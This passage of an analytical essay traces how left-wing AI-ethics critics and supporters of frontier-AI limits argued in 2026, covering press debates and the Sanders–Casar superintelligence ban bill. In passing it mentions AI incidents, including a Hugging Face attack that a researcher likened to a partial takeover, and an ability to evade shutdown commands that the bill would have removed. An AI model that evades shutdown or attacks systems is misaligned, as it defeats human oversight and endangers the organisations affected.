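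According to Transformer, people who hold that view mistake a description of how a model works for proof that the model doesn't matter. A system trained to predict one word across millions of different cases may have to build some representation of the world, even though the task sounds trivial. Developers now also train models to solve problems step by step. The article compares the mistake to an old argument about climate change, in which people pointed out that carbon dioxide makes up only 0.04% of the atmosphere. That figure is correct, but it doesn't measure how much heat the gas absorbs.

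The critics' influence is better documented here than in the White House, since writers repeated Bender's idea and sometimes her phrase. These writers were on the left and were not trying to prevent regulation, but their doubts could have helped its opponents by keeping left-wing groups out of campaigns for limits on frontier models. Transformer's four quotations show that the opinion was common among magazine writers, but not that a union or a senator declined to support a bill because of it. The article's main exception, Bernie Sanders, was also the most famous person on the American left.

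The disagreement became open in September. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* noted that "mostly left-leaning AI critics" were reflexively calling Coxon's warning another attempt to scare people. Its writer shared their suspicion and mocked researchers who compare personal estimates of the chance of extinction. But he thought the critics' response was too easy, because developers were rapidly building systems that often do things nobody intended.

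Jacobin published articles on both sides. Before his appeared, Seymour had written on X that AI risk was "100 percent bullshit" and that the industry had been using it "as a PR game" for over a decade. In *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, Leigh Phillips (2026) quoted the post and disagreed. He accepts that Silicon Valley has oversold its products before and that many predicted apocalypses never came. But he points out that the fable of the boy who cried wolf ends with a real wolf, and argues that the latest evidence still has to be examined despite past false alarms.

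Phillips therefore looks for sources with no AI company to promote. One is Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, who has warned of a systemic risk to banks. Another is Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that had shifted its evaluations from ethical concerns to cyberattacks and catastrophic risks. Ethics critics might regard that shift as proof that extinction talk displaces their subject, and they would have a case. Phillips argues that a person can find extinction implausible and still conclude that advanced AI is far more dangerous than the critics allow. He doesn't claim that either source predicts extinction.

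Nathan Robinson, the publisher of a left-wing magazine, had asked on X what the mechanism of extinction would be, and whether a robot would set up a secret laboratory to make a virus. This is a fair question, and Phillips's evidence about banks does not answer it. But a legislator deciding whether to require audits of the largest models doesn't need the answer, because an attack on the banking system would be reason enough.

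On 14 September The Nation, one of the four publications that Transformer had criticised, ran an article by David Futrelle under a headline about "AI risk deniers". Futrelle compared the incidents to finding a cockroach, which usually means there are many more. He quoted Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who investigated the Hugging Face attack, as saying that it felt "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover, though this was her impression rather than a measurement. The magazine concluded that the government should "regulate aggressively", so it remained suspicious of the companies even after changing its mind about the danger.

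The digital rights group Fight for the Future, which has led campaigns against the use of AI in surveillance and warfare, found wording that both sides of this argument could accept. In *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), the group's director, Evan Greer, said that "we can't really trust anything these self-interested billionaires say" but that their technology was still dangerous. She wanted strict regulation to hold companies accountable for the harm they had already done and prevent more. She asked lawmakers not to undermine open source models or entrench the largest companies.

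Greer's statement contains the capture argument, but an opponent of regulation would find it hard to use. She follows nearly every expression of distrust in the companies with a call for rules, so a short quotation can't easily separate the two. Truthout quoted her at length against Trump's "hoax" posts. Her two conditions could conflict with a particular bill, since a law that restricts the release of powerful models would also restrict open ones. But she stated them as requirements for a good law, not as reasons to have no law.

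### The Sanders–Casar bill

The strictest proposal for limits on frontier AI came from the left. Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned. Sanders's office said the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had made the bill necessary, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. Sanders and Casar presented the full bill on 23 September.

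The bill would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules and set up a process for reviewing models. The department would monitor frontier systems and supervise both the removal of dangerous abilities, such as evading a shutdown command, and the destruction of any superintelligence. Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* lists penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals and forced dissolution, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", for companies. The United States would also seek international agreements to stop other countries from building superintelligence.

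Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. A software engineer at Google DeepMind, speaking for himself, called an "existential catastrophe" the most likely outcome of the current path (Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026)). Their support is hard to reconcile with the idea that people in the industry talk about extinction to escape binding law, though their employers may still do so for that reason.

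Sanders treated extinction and present harms as compatible concerns. The Irish Times reports that he spoke that month at a conference where the right-wing populist Steve Bannon also appeared. Sanders talked about lost jobs, isolated young people, mass surveillance and threats to elections, and then about companies that say they are losing control of a dangerous technology. The bill is narrower. Its published summary contains no specific protection against discrimination or surveillance, although the new department would have a general duty to protect the public from AI's dangers.

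One report suggests that Gebru objected to this kind of legislation. MDZ's *el discurso apocalíptico de la IA es una cortina de humo*, an Argentine summary of her views, says that politicians act on company press releases without consulting expert mathematicians. It adds that the time between a technical announcement and a bill from Sanders keeps shrinking, and that the hurry produces badly drafted laws. Because the wording is MDZ's, in Spanish, and not her own, it is weak evidence of exactly what she thought of the bill.

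The complaint about drafting has some merit. The sponsors define superintelligence as AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains", or that is capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. Somebody would have to decide which domains count and how to test for the second ability without creating the danger. The complaint about press releases is less convincing, because Sanders's office cited break-ins at real organisations rather than a company's boast about mathematics.

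There is no evidence that any opponent of the bill quoted Gebru against it, the way Lofgren and Eshoo had quoted Bender against SB 1047. Doing so would have made little difference, because Republicans controlled both houses and had failed to agree on much weaker rules, and Johnson sent House members home a day early for the midterm campaign. On 22 September Trump told the United Nations General Assembly, "We will only encourage superintelligence" (Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*). He seemed to think the word was a better name for AI. Casar had to explain to reporters why the president's policy was alarming, and Sanders said he would "rather be called an alarmist" than be asleep at the wheel.

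### The ethics critics after September

The leading ethics critics did not change their minds about extinction that autumn. On 5 November Gebru appeared on a podcast whose host introduced the apocalyptic story as a possible "marketing scheme to seize natural resources and consolidate power" (Duran (2026), in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*). She described the environmental damage data centres do and said they are not really necessary. Acting on that argument would also restrict the industry, because companies need data centres to train the largest models.

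Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, drew a more useful distinction. She told Wired in November that real concerns about AI safety are different from "unsubstantiated extinction claims", in the words of the institute's *Press Archives*. She pointed to the established field of risk assessment, which has its own rigorous standards and methods. A regulator who took her advice would still scrutinize frontier models, by asking their developers for evidence of safety. Existential-risk advocates could support that requirement even if they thought she underestimated the danger.

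Late in November, Gebru argued on CNN against presenting AI mainly as a matter of national security. According to Fakti's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*, she thinks this framing draws attention away from discrimination and the power of a few companies, and that officials can use it to take decisions out of public debate. US senators had warned that month that AI might outpace efforts to protect banks, hospitals and energy systems. They were worried about attacks, not extinction, so Gebru was now objecting to more than the science fiction that critics had complained of in 2023. She still wanted citizens to help decide who should answer for AI systems and what restrictions to impose. Her 2026 Right Livelihood Award, given for her criticism of concentrated power in the AI industry, had also made her more prominent.

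By then Democrats had won both houses of Congress in the midterms. Duran called the results "a crushing blow to Silicon Valley's dreams", and a discussion that included a fellow of AI Now was headlined "Americans vote down data centers, AI and oligarchy". Sanders and Casar had said that their bill should be a top priority if Democrats won both houses. From January, the ethics critics' allies in Congress would have enough votes to pass AI laws, but not enough to override a veto by Trump. They would have to decide whether those laws should include limits on frontier models.
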